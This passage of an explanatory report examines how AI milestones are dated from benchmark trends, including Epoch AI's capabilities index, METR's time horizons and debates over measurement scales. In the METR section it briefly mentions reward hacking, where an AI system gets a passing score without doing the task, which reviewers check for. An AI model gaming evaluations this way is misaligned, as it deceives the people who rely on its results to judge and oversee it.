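The order of the top models is also uncertain. Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5, GPT-5.5 Pro 161.7 and Claude Opus 5 161.6, but each interval extends about 3 points either way. A forecaster can be more confident about how far the leading group has moved in two years than about which model is ahead.

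Estimates for old AI models can also change, because Epoch AI refits all the data whenever new scores arrive. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 142.5 in an early version of the index and 146.9 in a later one. Some of the increase may come from tests that gave the model more time to think. Still, 4.4 points is nearly four months of progress at the recent pace, so forecasters should record which version of the index they used.

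Epoch AI also publishes separate indices for software engineering, mathematics and cybersecurity. They show which AI models do better or worse than expected in a field. But its *Domain-specific ECI* warns against using them to measure long-term progress in different fields, so a forecaster can't date a coding milestone simply by extrapolating the software index.

### Why the hardest benchmarks are placed worst

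This method is least reliable at placing the milestones forecasters most want to date, which are those that current AI systems are far from reaching. When an AI model scores near zero, a large change in the benchmark's difficulty barely changes the expected score. With a slope of 0.21, an AI model 20 points below the benchmark's difficulty should score 1.5%, and one 30 points below should score 0.2%. That 10-point difference represents more than eight months of progress on the index, but on a test of 100 questions it changes the score by only one or two correct answers.

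The slope causes even more trouble. Suppose that two AI models with capabilities of 150 and 155 take a new test of 100 questions. The stronger one answers three correctly and the weaker one answers one or two:

| Weaker model's correct answers | Estimated slope | Estimated difficulty | Capability needed for 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.22 | 171 | 180 |
| 2 | 0.08 | 197 | 223 |

If the weaker model makes one lucky guess, its score moves closer to the stronger model's, and the curve looks shallower. The estimated difficulty then rises by 26 points, or nearly two years of progress, and the capability needed for a score of 90% rises by 43 points, or about three years. A real fit uses more AI models and discourages extreme slopes, so one answer wouldn't usually matter this much. But if every score is low, the data still can't show how quickly scores will rise later.

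Ho and colleagues think they probably overestimated the difficulty of the hardest benchmarks, because most scores on them lie on the flat part of the curve. A flat curve alone would make the estimates uncertain in both directions. The estimates will be too high only if something also makes the slope look too shallow, as lucky guesses do. A forecaster who relies on difficulties that are too high will predict dates that are too late.

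Epoch AI's rule about scores between 10% and 90% doesn't remove the problem, because it applies to AI models, not benchmarks. An AI model can qualify through four easier benchmarks and still score near zero on the hardest one.

Some milestones, such as Automated Coder, don't appear on the scale because no benchmark measures them. To place such a milestone on the scale, a forecaster would have to choose a benchmark score as a substitute and justify the choice.

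### A forecast from September 2024

Ho and colleagues tested their trend by extending it from the start of September 2024 and comparing the forecast with the following year's results. The forecast was slightly too low, and it fell further short when they included the sparse data from before 2023. In September 2024, OpenAI released its first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Every AI model that advanced the frontier after October was a reasoning model.

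They deliberately chose a difficult starting date, so the miss doesn't show how often such forecasts fail. The paper doesn't say whether they estimated the capabilities using only scores available in September 2024. A forecaster at the time would have had fewer benchmarks and less certain estimates of their difficulty.

The team then looked for a change in the trend by fitting two straight lines that meet at the point that best fits the data. That point was April 2024, when the rate rose from 0.352 to 0.689 units a year. Neither rate lies within the interval of 0.45 to 0.67 for the overall trend, because that interval assumes a single steady rate. Using later data, Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* also finds a break in April 2024, with a 90% acceleration. It also reports a smaller acceleration of 40% in METR's time horizons in October.

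The April break came five months before the first reasoning models, so those models can't fully explain it unless the break's date is off by several months. An error that large is possible because only a few AI models advance the frontier in any year.

### Detecting an acceleration

AI that helps with AI research could speed up progress again. To find out how soon their method would detect this, Ho and colleagues simulated sudden accelerations. In a typical simulation, capability rises steadily until the start of 2027 and then twice as fast, while new benchmarks keep getting harder at the old rate. Each simulated AI model is scored on a random quarter of the benchmarks, and the researchers discard scores near 0% or 100%. They then fit the scale to the remaining scores and check whether the slope of capability over time has increased by more than a set factor.

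With moderate noise, a doubling in the pace of progress was detectable within two to three months if it affected all AI models. Noise had the largest effect on detection time. Raising it from half the normal level to four times that level made detection take about four times as long on average. Larger accelerations were hardly any quicker to detect.

However, the method also reported accelerations in simulations that had none. The false-positive rate averaged 38% and ranged from 14% to 54%, depending on the noise and the length of the record. Suppose the method detects every real acceleration, and a forecaster thinks there is a 10% chance that progress has accelerated. Out of 1,000 such cases, the method would correctly report 100 accelerations and falsely report 342 (38% of the other 900). A reported acceleration would therefore raise the probability from 10% to only about 23%. Ho and colleagues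 recommend treating a reported acceleration as a reason to look for other evidence.

The simulations probably make detection look easier than it is, because the researchers generated the scores from the same equation they later fitted. Real scores are likely to fit that equation less well, because AI models specialize and benchmarks contain errors. The method can also miss a real change that falls just below its threshold. For example, a rule requiring a doubling would have excluded the 2024 acceleration, which was 1.95-fold.

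### Few AI models and many questions

An AI benchmark can have thousands of questions but published answers from only a few dozen AI models, whereas a human exam might have thousands of candidates and fifty questions. In *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) tested whether item response models still work under these conditions. They took realistic question difficulties and capabilities from six widely used benchmarks, simulated answers under three versions of the item response model, and compared four estimation methods over 18,000 combinations of settings.

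The classical methods could become impractical on large benchmarks. Methods that could handle the size sometimes gave unreliable rankings of AI models and estimates for individual questions when there were few models or their capabilities didn't follow a bell curve. Models' capabilities often cluster, since a company may release several similar versions at once and its competitors may soon catch up.

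These results apply most directly to forecasters who want to date individual tasks. The capabilities index is less affected because it has far more AI models than benchmarks. But clustering is still a problem, because the index's estimates for a new benchmark may depend on a handful of AI models with almost the same capability, and many scores from the same part of the scale don't improve those estimates much.

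### Gaps in the public record

In *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, Costa (2026) set out to forecast AI milestones from public data and concluded that the data couldn't support the forecast without strong extra assumptions. The resulting audit covers 62 selected AI systems and runs to August 12, 2026.

Only seven of the 62 systems have both an estimate of training compute and a METR time horizon. All 35 systems whose developers published the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) have a compute estimate, but none has a time horizon. Of the 27 closed systems, 26 have a time horizon, but 19 lack a compute estimate. A forecaster who wants to predict time horizons from compute therefore has seven data points, all from closed systems. The missing data also aren't random, because they depend on what companies choose to publish.

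Costa also examined how revising a benchmark affects its results, using seven systems that METR measured with both version 1.0 and version 1.1 of its time-horizon test. If the revision had only changed every horizon by the same percentage, the slope between the two versions would be 1 on a logarithmic scale. Costa estimated it at 1.21, with a 95% interval of 1.02 to 1.39, so a tenfold difference between two systems on the old test becomes about sixteenfold on the new one.

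This stretching makes progress look faster. Costa's slope would shorten METR's old doubling time from 165 days to about 137, close to the 131 days METR found with the new tasks. Much of the difference between METR's two estimates may therefore come from the test rather than from AI systems. A forecaster who joined old and new measurements without converting them would mistake the change of test for faster progress.

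The estimate of 1.21 is uncertain because it is based on seven systems and treats the old measurements as exact. Costa calculates that a comparison this small could reliably distinguish a slope from 1 only if the difference were about 25% or more. Detecting a 10% difference would take roughly 31 systems with the same noise and range of scores.

The result of comparing two different tests can depend on the link function. Costa compared MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, with its harder successor MMLU-Pro, using six AI models that took both. The slope was 0.98 with a logistic link, which suggests that the new test merely shifted the scale, but 1.31 with the raw percentages, which suggests that it stretched the scale.

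The record also depends heavily on METR's time-horizon program, which produced 52 of the 71 quantitative measurements and findings (73%). These results share tasks and methods, so a fault in the tasks could affect all of them, and they are much less informative than 52 independent studies would be. The percentage describes Costa's selection, which was built around compute and time horizons, not AI testing as a whole. The capabilities index uses a wider range of tests, although many of its AI models have scores on only a few of them.

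### What a dated forecast should report

Costa concludes that forecasts can still be useful with incomplete data, provided that readers can see where the extrapolation begins. The audit recommends that every dated forecast report at least six things:

1. What the forecast is about, including the exact target and the tasks or systems it covers.
2. Which benchmark and version it uses, how the questions have changed, and how the forecaster converted scores between versions.
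3. Which AI model the testers used, with what software, tools, grading method and computing budget.
4. Which systems have all the measurements the forecast relates to one another, and how the forecaster handled missing data.
5. Where the measurements came from, how far the sources depend on one another, and whether anyone independent repeated them.
6. How the forecaster will test the method on past data, with the procedure fixed in advance and a score for the probabilities or a count of how often the intervals contain the outcome.

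The forecast in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* meets only some of these requirements. Ho and colleagues published their code, listed their benchmarks and explained how they put the scores on one scale. But many of the scores come from outside tests that used different software and computing budgets. The researchers also chose the September 2024 starting date knowing that reasoning models had arrived that month, so the test wasn't fixed in advance.

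## Whether distances on the difficulty scale mean anything

A forecaster can date a milestone from the capabilities index by dividing its distance from today's best AI models by the yearly rate of progress. This requires an interval scale, on which ten points stand for the same amount of capability everywhere. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* that no such scale exists for AI. Benchmark scores are decent evidence of which model is more capable, but the size of the gap comes from the link function, the curve researchers assume relates capability to score.

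### How the curve sets the distances

Suppose that four AI models score 50%, 73%, 88% and 95% on a benchmark. The table compares the distances between them under the logistic curve, which Epoch AI uses, and under a straight line, with the first step set to 1:

| Improvement | Distance with the logistic curve | Distance with a straight line |
|---|---|---|
| 50% to 73% | 1 | 1 |
| 73% to 88% | 1 | 0.7 |
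| 88% to 95% | 1 | 0.3 |

Both curves put the models in the same order and, as Lewis points out, fit the scores collected by Ho and colleagues about equally well (R² of 0.864 and 0.868).

Better data can sometimes show which curve is right. Chess ratings once used a bell curve and switched to a logistic curve because weak players beat strong ones more often than the bell curve predicted. But AI benchmark scores are almost all noise near 0% and 100%, where the curves differ most.

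If each benchmark can have its own curve, no amount of data can determine the distances on the scale. *Artificiality's First Exam* (2026) cites a result from the 1970s that any order-preserving change to the estimated abilities gives an equally valid model. For example, if you replaced every capability C with 2ᶜ and bent each benchmark's curve to match, the predicted scores would be unchanged, but the steps from 1 to 2 and from 2 to 3, which used to be equal, would now be 2 and 4 units long.

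*Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) explains that a scale's type is defined by how its numbers may be changed. On an interval scale, only the zero and the unit may change, as when converting Celsius to Fahrenheit, while an ordinal scale allows any change that preserves the order. The capabilities index counts as an interval scale only because its equation gives every benchmark the same curve, apart from position and steepness. Lewis doubts that real benchmarks are that similar.

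### Rasch and Mokken scaling

Researchers can make strong assumptions and get meaningful distances, or avoid those assumptions and get only an order. Lewis illustrates this choice with two methods from psychology and the social sciences.

The Rasch model is an item response model in which every question has the same slope. One extra unit of capability then multiplies the odds of success by 2.72 on every question. This raises an AI model's chance of success from 50% to 73% on a question at its original level, and from 12% to 27% on a question two units harder. The unit therefore has a fixed meaning, much as a lead of 100 rating points in chess means about a 64% chance of winning against any opponent.

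Epoch AI's index lacks this property because its benchmarks have different slopes. A ten-point increase in the index multiplies the odds of success by about 8 on ARC-AGI but only by about 2 on WeirdML. *Position* (2025) notes that with unequal slopes, two AI models with the same accuracy can also receive different ability estimates, depending on which questions they got wrong.

Researchers could try to build a Rasch scale for AI by keeping only benchmarks with nearly equal slopes. They would have to check the scale against other data, since benchmarks chosen to fit the Rasch model will fit it. Even then, the unit would measure the odds of answering benchmark questions correctly. Lewis argues that an AI model that beats another in 99.9% of coding contests isn't necessarily a thousand times better at coding.

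Mokken scaling assumes only that more capable models do at least as well on every question. The curves can have any shape as long as they never fall, so researchers can keep far more of their data, but they get only an order, not distances. The method that Hardy and colleagues use to find faulty questions belongs to this tradition.

Distances also disappear when the results form a perfect Guttman scale, with no exceptions to the order of difficulty. An item response model estimates distances from such exceptions, such as a weak AI model's occasional success on a hard question. Joel Michell, a critic of psychological measurement, finds it suspicious that better measurement would make the distances disappear. Lewis is less sure, because a gradual curve can carry more information than a strict threshold if the exceptions reflect ability and not just measurement error.

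### Did AI speed up in 2024, or did the tests change?

Lewis considers the exact shape of the curve a fairly minor problem in practice. The index has a correlation of about 0.97 with the models' rank, so a chart of ranks looks much like a chart of the index. As Lewis accepts, this is weak evidence that the distances are meaningless, because any quantity that follows a bell curve, such as people's height in centimeters, has a correlation of about 0.98 with its own rank.

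Rank would be a bad measure of progress because it depends on release schedules. If a company releases one much stronger model, the top rank rises by one, but if it releases the same improvement as 100 small upgrades, the top rank rises by 100. Lewis is mainly concerned that the index depends similarly on the supply of benchmarks. Researchers design benchmarks to distinguish between current and upcoming AI models, so the tests change along with the models.

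Using Epoch AI's public code, Lewis found that benchmarks released since 2024 separate models about 1.5 times as sharply, on average, as older ones. Without the penalty that pulls the slopes toward zero, the ratio is about 2. Many of the new benchmarks test mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, which are the strengths of the reasoning models that arrived at about the same time.

Steeper benchmarks aren't a problem by themselves, since the equation gives each benchmark its own slope. But new benchmarks are a problem if they measure a different mix of skills. Suppose AI models' knowledge and reasoning both improve by 6 points a year until 2024. Companies then concentrate on reasoning, which improves by 10 points a year while knowledge improves by 2. Overall progress stays at 6 points a year if the two skills count equally, but if new benchmarks raise the weight of reasoning to three-quarters,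 measured progress rises to 8 points a year, an apparent acceleration of a third.

METR's time horizons also grew faster in 2024, but this may not be independent confirmation, because Lewis suspects a similar fault in METR's test. Roughly the shortest quarter of its tasks are single software actions, while most of the rest resemble chains of such actions. If an AI model's success rate on each action rises from 90% to 95%, its success rate on a chain of ten rises from 35% to 60%. Steady progress could therefore look faster once models move on to the longer tasks.

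Lewis calls this explanation far from conclusive. The benchmarks may have become steeper, in which case the equation correctly allows for it. The slopes of older benchmarks may also look too shallow because most of the results come from recent models, which score close to 100% on them. Lewis had to look up some release dates by hand and did not refit the index using only old or only new benchmarks.

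A more direct test would keep the benchmarks fixed. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026), which tracks the price of AI services, comes close to this with a capability scale that includes only benchmarks with at least ten scores on each side of July 1, 2024, and enough variation in later models' scores. If the 2024 acceleration still appeared on benchmarks like these, a change of tests would be a much less plausible explanation.

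### Benchmarks as warped rulers

*AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* (Lizka, 2026) makes a related argument about single benchmarks. Most are collections of tasks scored by the fraction solved, so the designers' choice of tasks stretches some parts of the scale and compresses others. FrontierMath, for instance, had 300 problems in its original three tiers, so a jump of 20 percentage points means 60 more solved problems. The model may have become much better at mathematics or learned one skill that 60 similar problems require.

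Lizka thinks benchmarks are still useful for roughly ranking models and for checking whether AI has reached a milestone, but advises against extrapolating their trends. Combining many benchmarks may not help much, because their designers face similar pressures. Twenty benchmarks that show the same trend may be worth only about three independent data points.

Lizka is more comfortable with measures in natural units, including METR's time horizon, but Lewis is not. Measuring the horizon in hours doesn't guarantee that each extra hour represents the same gain in capability. Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% time horizon of 293 minutes, and its successor, Opus 4.6, had one of 719 minutes. If capability were proportional to the time horizon, that single upgrade would be a bigger advance than everything in the history of AI up to Opus 4.5. Lewis suggests that the time people need for a task rises exponentially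 with its difficulty, in which case capability would be closer to the logarithm of the horizon.

### Epoch AI's case for the index

Epoch AI describes the index as linear, meaning that in theory a jump from 100 to 110 should be as "impressive" as one from 140 to 150. It does not claim that all other measures rise in proportion to the index. When the index launched, for instance, a gain of 5 points corresponded to roughly a doubling of METR's time horizon. In the discussion under *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, Epoch AI staff acknowledge that the index is an abstract number and that no particular score represents AGI.

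People's impressions don't always match the distances. Ho and colleagues estimate that GPT-5's lead over GPT-4 may be about double GPT-4's lead over GPT-3, though many people found the earlier jump more impressive. They suggest that the many releases between GPT-4 and GPT-5 made the later jump feel smaller, or that sparse data on older models made the estimates unreliable. Lewis sees the mismatch as a sign that the distances come from the model's assumptions.

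The best support for the index comes from comparing it with other measures. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) examined the index, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, a combined mathematics score and a score based on WeirdML. For each measure, it fitted eight curves to the early data. The curves ranged from steady progress to growth that becomes infinite at a finite date. It checked how well each curve predicted later results, then added one more observation and repeated the process.

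Progress had sped up on three of the four measures. For those three, the best predictions came from separate straight lines for reasoning models and other models, with reasoning models improving about two to three times as fast. The main conclusions held under four ways of selecting the data. For the fourth measure, WeirdML, a single straight line predicted best. Epoch AI suggests that companies have not trained their models for WeirdML's conditions, which allow only five attempts and no outside tools. Epoch AI also had only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models, too little to detect a change reliably.

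Lewis's explanation also fits the WeirdML result. WeirdML is a single benchmark with a shallow slope, so a switch from old benchmarks to new ones could not have distorted its trend.

The other measures are not fully independent of the index. The mathematics score uses the same logistic equation and some of the same benchmarks. METR's time horizon is a better check, because METR measures a task's difficulty by how long people need to complete it, and the index did not include METR's tasks when it launched. But the three measures that sped up all mostly cover programming and mathematics, where reinforcement learning works best. Together, they are good evidence that AI began to improve faster at such tasks in 2024, but they can't establish how much faster general capability grew.

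### How a change of scale moves a date

Suppose the best AI model has a capability of 1 at the start of 2024, 2 at the start of 2025 and 3 at the start of 2026. A straight line through these points reaches a milestone with a difficulty of 5 at the start of 2028.

If we instead raise two to the power of each value, the capabilities become 2, 4 and 8, and the milestone becomes 32. The best-fitting straight line rises by 3 units a year and passes through 4.67 at the start of 2025. It reaches 32 after another (32 − 4.67) ÷ 3 = 9.1 years, in early 2034. Taking logarithms of the original values brings the date forward to late 2026.

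| Milestone on the original scale | Original scale | Powers of two | Logarithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | start of 2027 | late 2028 | mid-2026 |
| 5 | start of 2028 | early 2034 | late 2026 |
| 6 | start of 2029 | late 2044 | early 2027 |

The order of the milestones is the same on all three scales, and so are the dates of milestones that AI has already passed. A milestone at 2.5 becomes 5.7 in powers of two, but the 2026 model is still the first of the three models to reach it. The scales give different dates only for future milestones, and the differences grow with the distance to the milestone.

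The dates depend on the scale and the curve together. A forecaster who switched to powers of two and replaced the straight line with an exponential curve would get 2028 again. The forecaster therefore needs to defend the assumption that progress follows a straight line on one particular scale.

The capabilities index and METR's time horizon are related much as the first two scales are, since equal steps on the index correspond roughly to doublings of the horizon. If the horizon was 12 hours in February 2026 and 40 hours that November, a straight line in hours would reach a working year of 2,000 hours in about 2079. With the doubling times at the start of this report, the horizon would reach that length in 2028 or 2029.

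The usual intervals don't include this uncertainty. The three original capabilities lie exactly on a straight line, so a standard formula would give the 2028 date an interval of zero width.

### Is it enough that past progress was regular?

A forecaster might reply that the scale doesn't have to measure true capability, as long as past progress on it was regular. For example, forecasters don't extrapolate time horizons with a straight line in hours, because the record clearly doesn't follow one.

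However, any record of rising capability can be made perfectly regular by defining a model's capability as the date on which AI first reached that level. Progress is then always exactly one year per year. This scale is useless for forecasting because nobody can place a future milestone on it without already knowing when AI will reach it. Regularity is evidence only if researchers built the scale without using dates and can place the milestone on it in advance. The index meets the first condition but often fails the second, since it places the hardest benchmarks poorly and leaves out milestones such as Automated Coder.

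Recent progress on the index has been very regular. Epoch AI fitted a line to the 13 reasoning models that set a new record between September 2024 and June 2026. The line rises by 14 points a year, and all 13 models are within about 2.2 points of it, which is equal to eight weeks of progress. By September 1, 2026, no model in the data had beaten the June record, which left the best score about 2.7 points below the line.

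A good fit is weaker evidence for a difficulty scale than it seems, because record scores can only go up. In the example with three capabilities, a straight line fits well on every scale, with an R² of 1 on the original scale, 0.96 with powers of two and 0.98 with logarithms. But the predicted date for the same milestone ranges from 2026 to 2034, depending on the scale.

Successful forecasts would be stronger evidence. Researchers would have to hold the scale fixed, estimate the difficulty of several benchmarks on which every model still scores poorly, and predict when AI will reach a given score on each. If the dates were about right, the distances would be useful for forecasting whether or not they measured true capability. The case would be stronger still if the predictions worked for different kinds of tasks and researchers understood what kept progress steady.

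A scale that has predicted dates well so far can stop doing so. Before reasoning models, the best score on the index rose by about 6 points a year. Extending that line puts a score of 150 in mid-2027, but GPT-5 reached it in August 2025, nearly two years earlier. The forecast would have been wrong whether the change came from the models or from the tests. Regular progress in the past also doesn't determine which curve to extend. For each of the three measures that sped up, Epoch AI found that several accelerating curves predicted the data about as well as the best one, but these curves can give very different dates further out.

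Better units wouldn't solve this problem. Lewis considers economic measures the least bad summary of AI progress, and a dollar of revenue is a well-defined unit. But a commenter on *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* notes that extrapolating Anthropic's revenue would make it equal to the rest of the world economy's output in about three years.

A forecaster can vary the difficulty scale, as robust Bayesian analysis varies the prior, and report the full range of dates. Some scales are too implausible to include. Lewis accepts that people can compare some distances, and that capability is closer to linear in the index than in, say, its 250th power. If all the plausible scales give dates for a milestone within a few months of one another, the choice of scale hardly matters. If the dates are decades apart, the forecaster should either report an interval that wide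 or give a specific reason for preferring one scale.

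## Dates from extrapolated capability trends

A forecaster who accepts a difficulty scale can turn distances on it into dates by assuming a rate of progress. The arithmetic is simple, but an error in any input can move the date by months or years.

### Calculating a crossing date

The time until the best AI models score 50% on a benchmark is:

years to crossing = (D − C) ÷ r

- **D** is the difficulty of the benchmark.
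- **C** is the capability of the best AI model at the starting date.
- **r** is the yearly rise in the best available capability.

On the scale that Ho and colleagues built, GPT-5 had a capability of 2.65 in August 2025. The best available capability was rising by 0.55 units a year, a rate they estimated from record-setting models since 2023. A hypothetical benchmark with a difficulty of 4.0 is 1.35 units above GPT-5, so the crossing takes 1.35 ÷ 0.55 = 2.5 years. The table shows how the date moves when one input changes:

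| Change | Time from August 2025 | Crossing date |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.5 years | January 2028 |
| Rate of 0.67 (top of the 95% interval) | 2.0 years | August 2027 |
| Rate of 0.45 (bottom of the interval) | 3.0 years | August 2028 |
| Difficulty 0.3 lower | 1.9 years | July 2027 |
| Difficulty 0.3 higher | 3.0 years | August 2028 |
| Score of 80% instead of 50%, with a slope of 2 | 3.7 years | April 2029 |

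For the last row, the link function has to give 80%, so the slope times (C − D) must equal ln(0.8/0.2), or 1.39. With a slope of 2, the AI model must be 0.69 units above the benchmark's difficulty, which takes another 15 months. If the slope were 1, it would take 30 months.

The interval of 2.0 to 3.0 years includes only the uncertainty in the rate. If 0.3 is the standard error of the difficulty, and the errors in difficulty and rate are independent, the 95% interval for the crossing is about 1.4 to 3.8 years, more than twice as wide.

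An error of 0.3 in a benchmark's difficulty moves its date by about six and a half months, however far off the benchmark is, but an error in the rate of progress has a larger effect on the date when the wait is longer. For a benchmark four units above GPT-5, the interval for the rate alone gives a wait of 6 to 9 years.

Capability also rises in jumps, because developers release models one at a time. Thirteen models set records on Epoch AI's index between September 2024 and June 2026, or one every seven or eight weeks, so waiting for the next release typically adds a few weeks to an extrapolated date.

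### METR's time horizon

METR's time horizon measures difficulty in human working time instead of index points. METR fits a curve to each AI system's results:

log-odds of success = a − b × log₂(t)

Here t is the time a human expert needs for the task. If p is the chance of success, the log-odds are ln(p/(1 − p)). These are zero when p is 50%, so the 50% horizon is 2^(a/b).

The slope b determines the horizon at other success rates. With b = 0.6, a system with a 50% horizon of 40 hours has an 80% horizon of about 8 hours and a 99% horizon of about 12 minutes. To reach 80% success on 40-hour tasks, its horizon would have to double another 2.3 times, which would take about 10 months at 131 days per doubling. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because they would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

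The human times come from skilled contractors with about five years of relevant experience on average. METR asks them to work as fast as they can and takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts. Fithian reports that a task typically gets about four human attempts, and that METR used an expert's estimate for the 29% of its 228 tasks that had no valid measured time. Each AI system then attempts every task six times. Reviewers check the runs for reward hacking, where a system gets a passing score without doing the task.

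Kinniment and colleagues published the latest measurements in November 2026. Faisal reports from that update that the horizon is doubling every 3.6 months. If that rate continues, the horizon will rise from about 40 hours to a working month (about 167 hours) around July 2027. Metavert also projects month-long tasks for mid-2027.

The update includes longer tasks and some that require judgment, two of which Newsroom America describes. In one, AI systems designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful. In the other, AI systems scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. A forecast based on the 3.6-month doubling time therefore applies to work that a computer can check, and may be far too early for a milestone that depends on choosing what to work on.

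METR lists several other limits of its time horizon estimates. The time horizon measures how long tasks take people, not how long an AI system can work unattended, and systems are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The human times probably overstate how long someone who already knows the project would need. AI systems also do worse on messy tasks, and much worse when METR scores the whole result instead of relying on automatic tests.

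METR found similar exponential trends outside software, but at very different levels. It expects horizons across economically valuable tasks to span several orders of magnitude. If a field's horizon is a hundredth of software's and doubles every 131 days, it is 6.6 doublings, or about 2.4 years, behind software.

Naam argues that the gap between the benchmark and real work is growing. In Naam's comparison for September 2026, the 80% horizon extrapolated from Epoch AI's index is 26.7 hours. That is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's, which implies that the companies' own horizons were about 12 and 9 minutes. OpenAI's figure also grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolation.

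Part of this gap probably comes from the extrapolation. The 80% horizon that METR published in May was 3.1 hours, and reaching 26.7 hours by September would take three doublings in four months, faster than any doubling time METR has reported. But the extrapolation alone can't explain a 133-fold gap, because even the measured 3.1 hours is about 15 times OpenAI's later internal figure.

### How uncertain the horizons are

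Claude Opus 4.6 has an estimated time horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). That interval spans 3.6 doublings, or about 16 months of progress at 131 days per doubling. Cotra, who works at METR, explains that the interval is wide because the test has few very long tasks, the human completion times for those tasks are more often guesses, and the best systems had nearly saturated the test.

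A trend line through many systems is less sensitive to an error in any one of them. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, tested how errors in the human times affect METR's results, since METR treats those times as exact. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but the horizons were less stable:

- Including the uncertainty in the human times widened the horizons' intervals by 14%.
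- Taking account of failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%.
- A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people moved the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

If the same error multiplies every human time by 2.3, all the horizons rise by the same factor and the doubling time doesn't change. But the crossing date still moves by 1.2 doublings, or about five months at 131 days per doubling.

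An error that grows with task length would also change the doubling time. Such an error could arise if METR gave the harder tasks to stronger contractors, which ErnestScribbler couldn't test. Stronger contractors finish sooner, so the long tasks would look shorter than they are, which would hide some of the progress on them.

Fithian found that task difficulty is flat between 2 and 30 minutes of human time, which points to a possible error in the other direction. The record since 2023 starts with GPT-4, which had a horizon of about 4 minutes, so some of the early doublings may have required little gain in capability. Above 30 minutes, difficulty rises roughly with the logarithm of human time, so later doublings should be harder. Fithian does not dispute that horizons have grown exponentially, and the November update shows no sign of doublings slowing.

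### Human times without new human tests

Timing people on every new benchmark is expensive. Liu, Gala and colleagues (2026), in *BRIDGE*, estimate human times from AI results instead:

1. Collect the successes and failures of many AI models on tasks from several benchmarks. Liu and colleagues had results for 51% of the possible pairs of model and task.
2. Fit an item response model to these results.
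3. Take the tasks for which METR has human times, and fit a straight line between their difficulty and the logarithm of those times.
4. Use that line to convert the difficulty of any other task into an estimated human time.

The line fitted METR's 170 tasks well, with an R² of 0.81. Each extra unit of difficulty multiplied the human time by 2.26, so a task five units harder than a one-hour task should take a person about 59 hours. The researchers applied the line to benchmarks of software repair, machine learning, office work and cybersecurity, and report that the estimates agree well with the available human times.

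They then took the best AI model from each two-month period and converted its capability into a time horizon. The horizon doubled about every six months. One unit of difficulty is 1.18 doublings, so the best models gain a unit about every seven months. In about 21 months, the best models would have a 50% success rate on a task three units beyond today's best model.

Liu and colleagues regard this as independent support for METR's trend, but it is only partly independent, because the conversion relies on METR's human times. If each additional unit of difficulty multiplied human time by 2 instead of 2.26, the same gains in capability would give a doubling time of seven months. A straight-line fit can also have an R² of 0.81 despite a bend in the middle of the trend, such as the one Fithian found.

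The method does not help much with distant milestones. Liu and colleagues left out cybersecurity tasks that no AI model had solved, because estimates of their difficulty would be unreliable. A forecaster could ask people how long an unsolved task takes, but that estimate would not come from AI results.

### Four skills and two kinds of order

A September 2026 version of the capabilities index replaces the single capability with four skills and includes people as test-takers. It appears to be the closest AI counterpart to archaeological dating with order constraints. This version is meant to account for tests on which people and AI models have opposite strengths. Most people score almost perfectly on visual puzzles but near chance on graduate-level science questions, while many AI models do the reverse.

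Each benchmark has a weight for each skill, and the link function converts the weighted sum of the skills into an expected score. The curve starts at the score expected from random guessing, such as 25% on a test with four options. Because the weighted skills are added, a strong skill can make up for a weak one. The developers also tried a version in which a benchmark requires all its skills at once, but the fitting program did not converge.

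They named the skills after the benchmarks that depend on them most:

| Skill | Typical benchmarks | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Fluid intelligence | Abstract puzzles | AI passes domain experts by spring 2027 and top performers by mid-2028 |
| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | Biology, chemistry and mathematics questions | AI has probably passed every human group |
| Agentic capabilities | Long tasks such as software projects | AI reaches skilled generalists around August 2026 and passes committees of experts by mid-2027 |
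| Legacy question answering | Older, mostly saturated tests | None, because nobody has run these tests on the latest models |

Only 6% of the possible pairs of test-taker and benchmark have a score, and the average test-taker has scores on about six benchmarks. Without further assumptions, repeated runs of the program gave different sets of skills, so the developers added two kinds of order.

The order on the human groups is strict. Domain experts must be at least as good as skilled generalists at every skill, and a committee must be at least as good as any of its members. The order is partial because it doesn't compare top performers with committees of experts. It also doesn't specify the size of any gap.

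The order on AI models assumes that each release improves on the previous one in the same family, and by more after a longer wait, but the scores can override this assumption. The runs still gave two different sets of skills with only the human order, but agreed on one set when both orders were used. With both orders, the index also predicted left-out scores better than the versions without the orders or with a single capability.

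Unlike a layer model in archaeology, which puts dates in order, this index puts abilities in order and gets its dates by extrapolation. Requiring one human group to be better than another could still push their estimates apart if the groups have almost the same ability and only a few noisy scores. AI would then seem to pass them at different times. The agentic skill is most at risk, because its human estimates rely on only a handful of measurements.

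The expectation of improvement uses the time between releases, so some of the steady progress on this index comes from an assumption about time. That makes steady progress on it weaker evidence for extrapolation than steady progress on a scale fitted without dates.

The developers forecast dates by extending the highest ability recorded so far at the rate it had grown over a recent 18-month period. They repeated this for many sets of ability estimates that fit the scores, which gave a range of dates. Some of the 95% ranges extend several years further, and those for agentic skill are the widest.

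The headline dates come from six of the ten runs. The other four found the same skills and fitted the scores equally well, but placed the human groups differently. In those four runs, AI will soon pass every human group in agentic skill, while the best models are still below the average person in fluid intelligence. Where a run ends can depend on where it starts, so the six-to-four split doesn't give the headline version a 60% chance of being right. The developers report both sets of dates, but a forecaster who quotes only the headline intervals leaves out the disagreement between runs.

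The developers also checked the index's calibration. For each score, they calculated how much of the predicted distribution lay below it. If the predictions are well calibrated, about a tenth of the scores fall in each tenth of the distribution. Too many fell near the middle, so the intervals for scores were wider than necessary.

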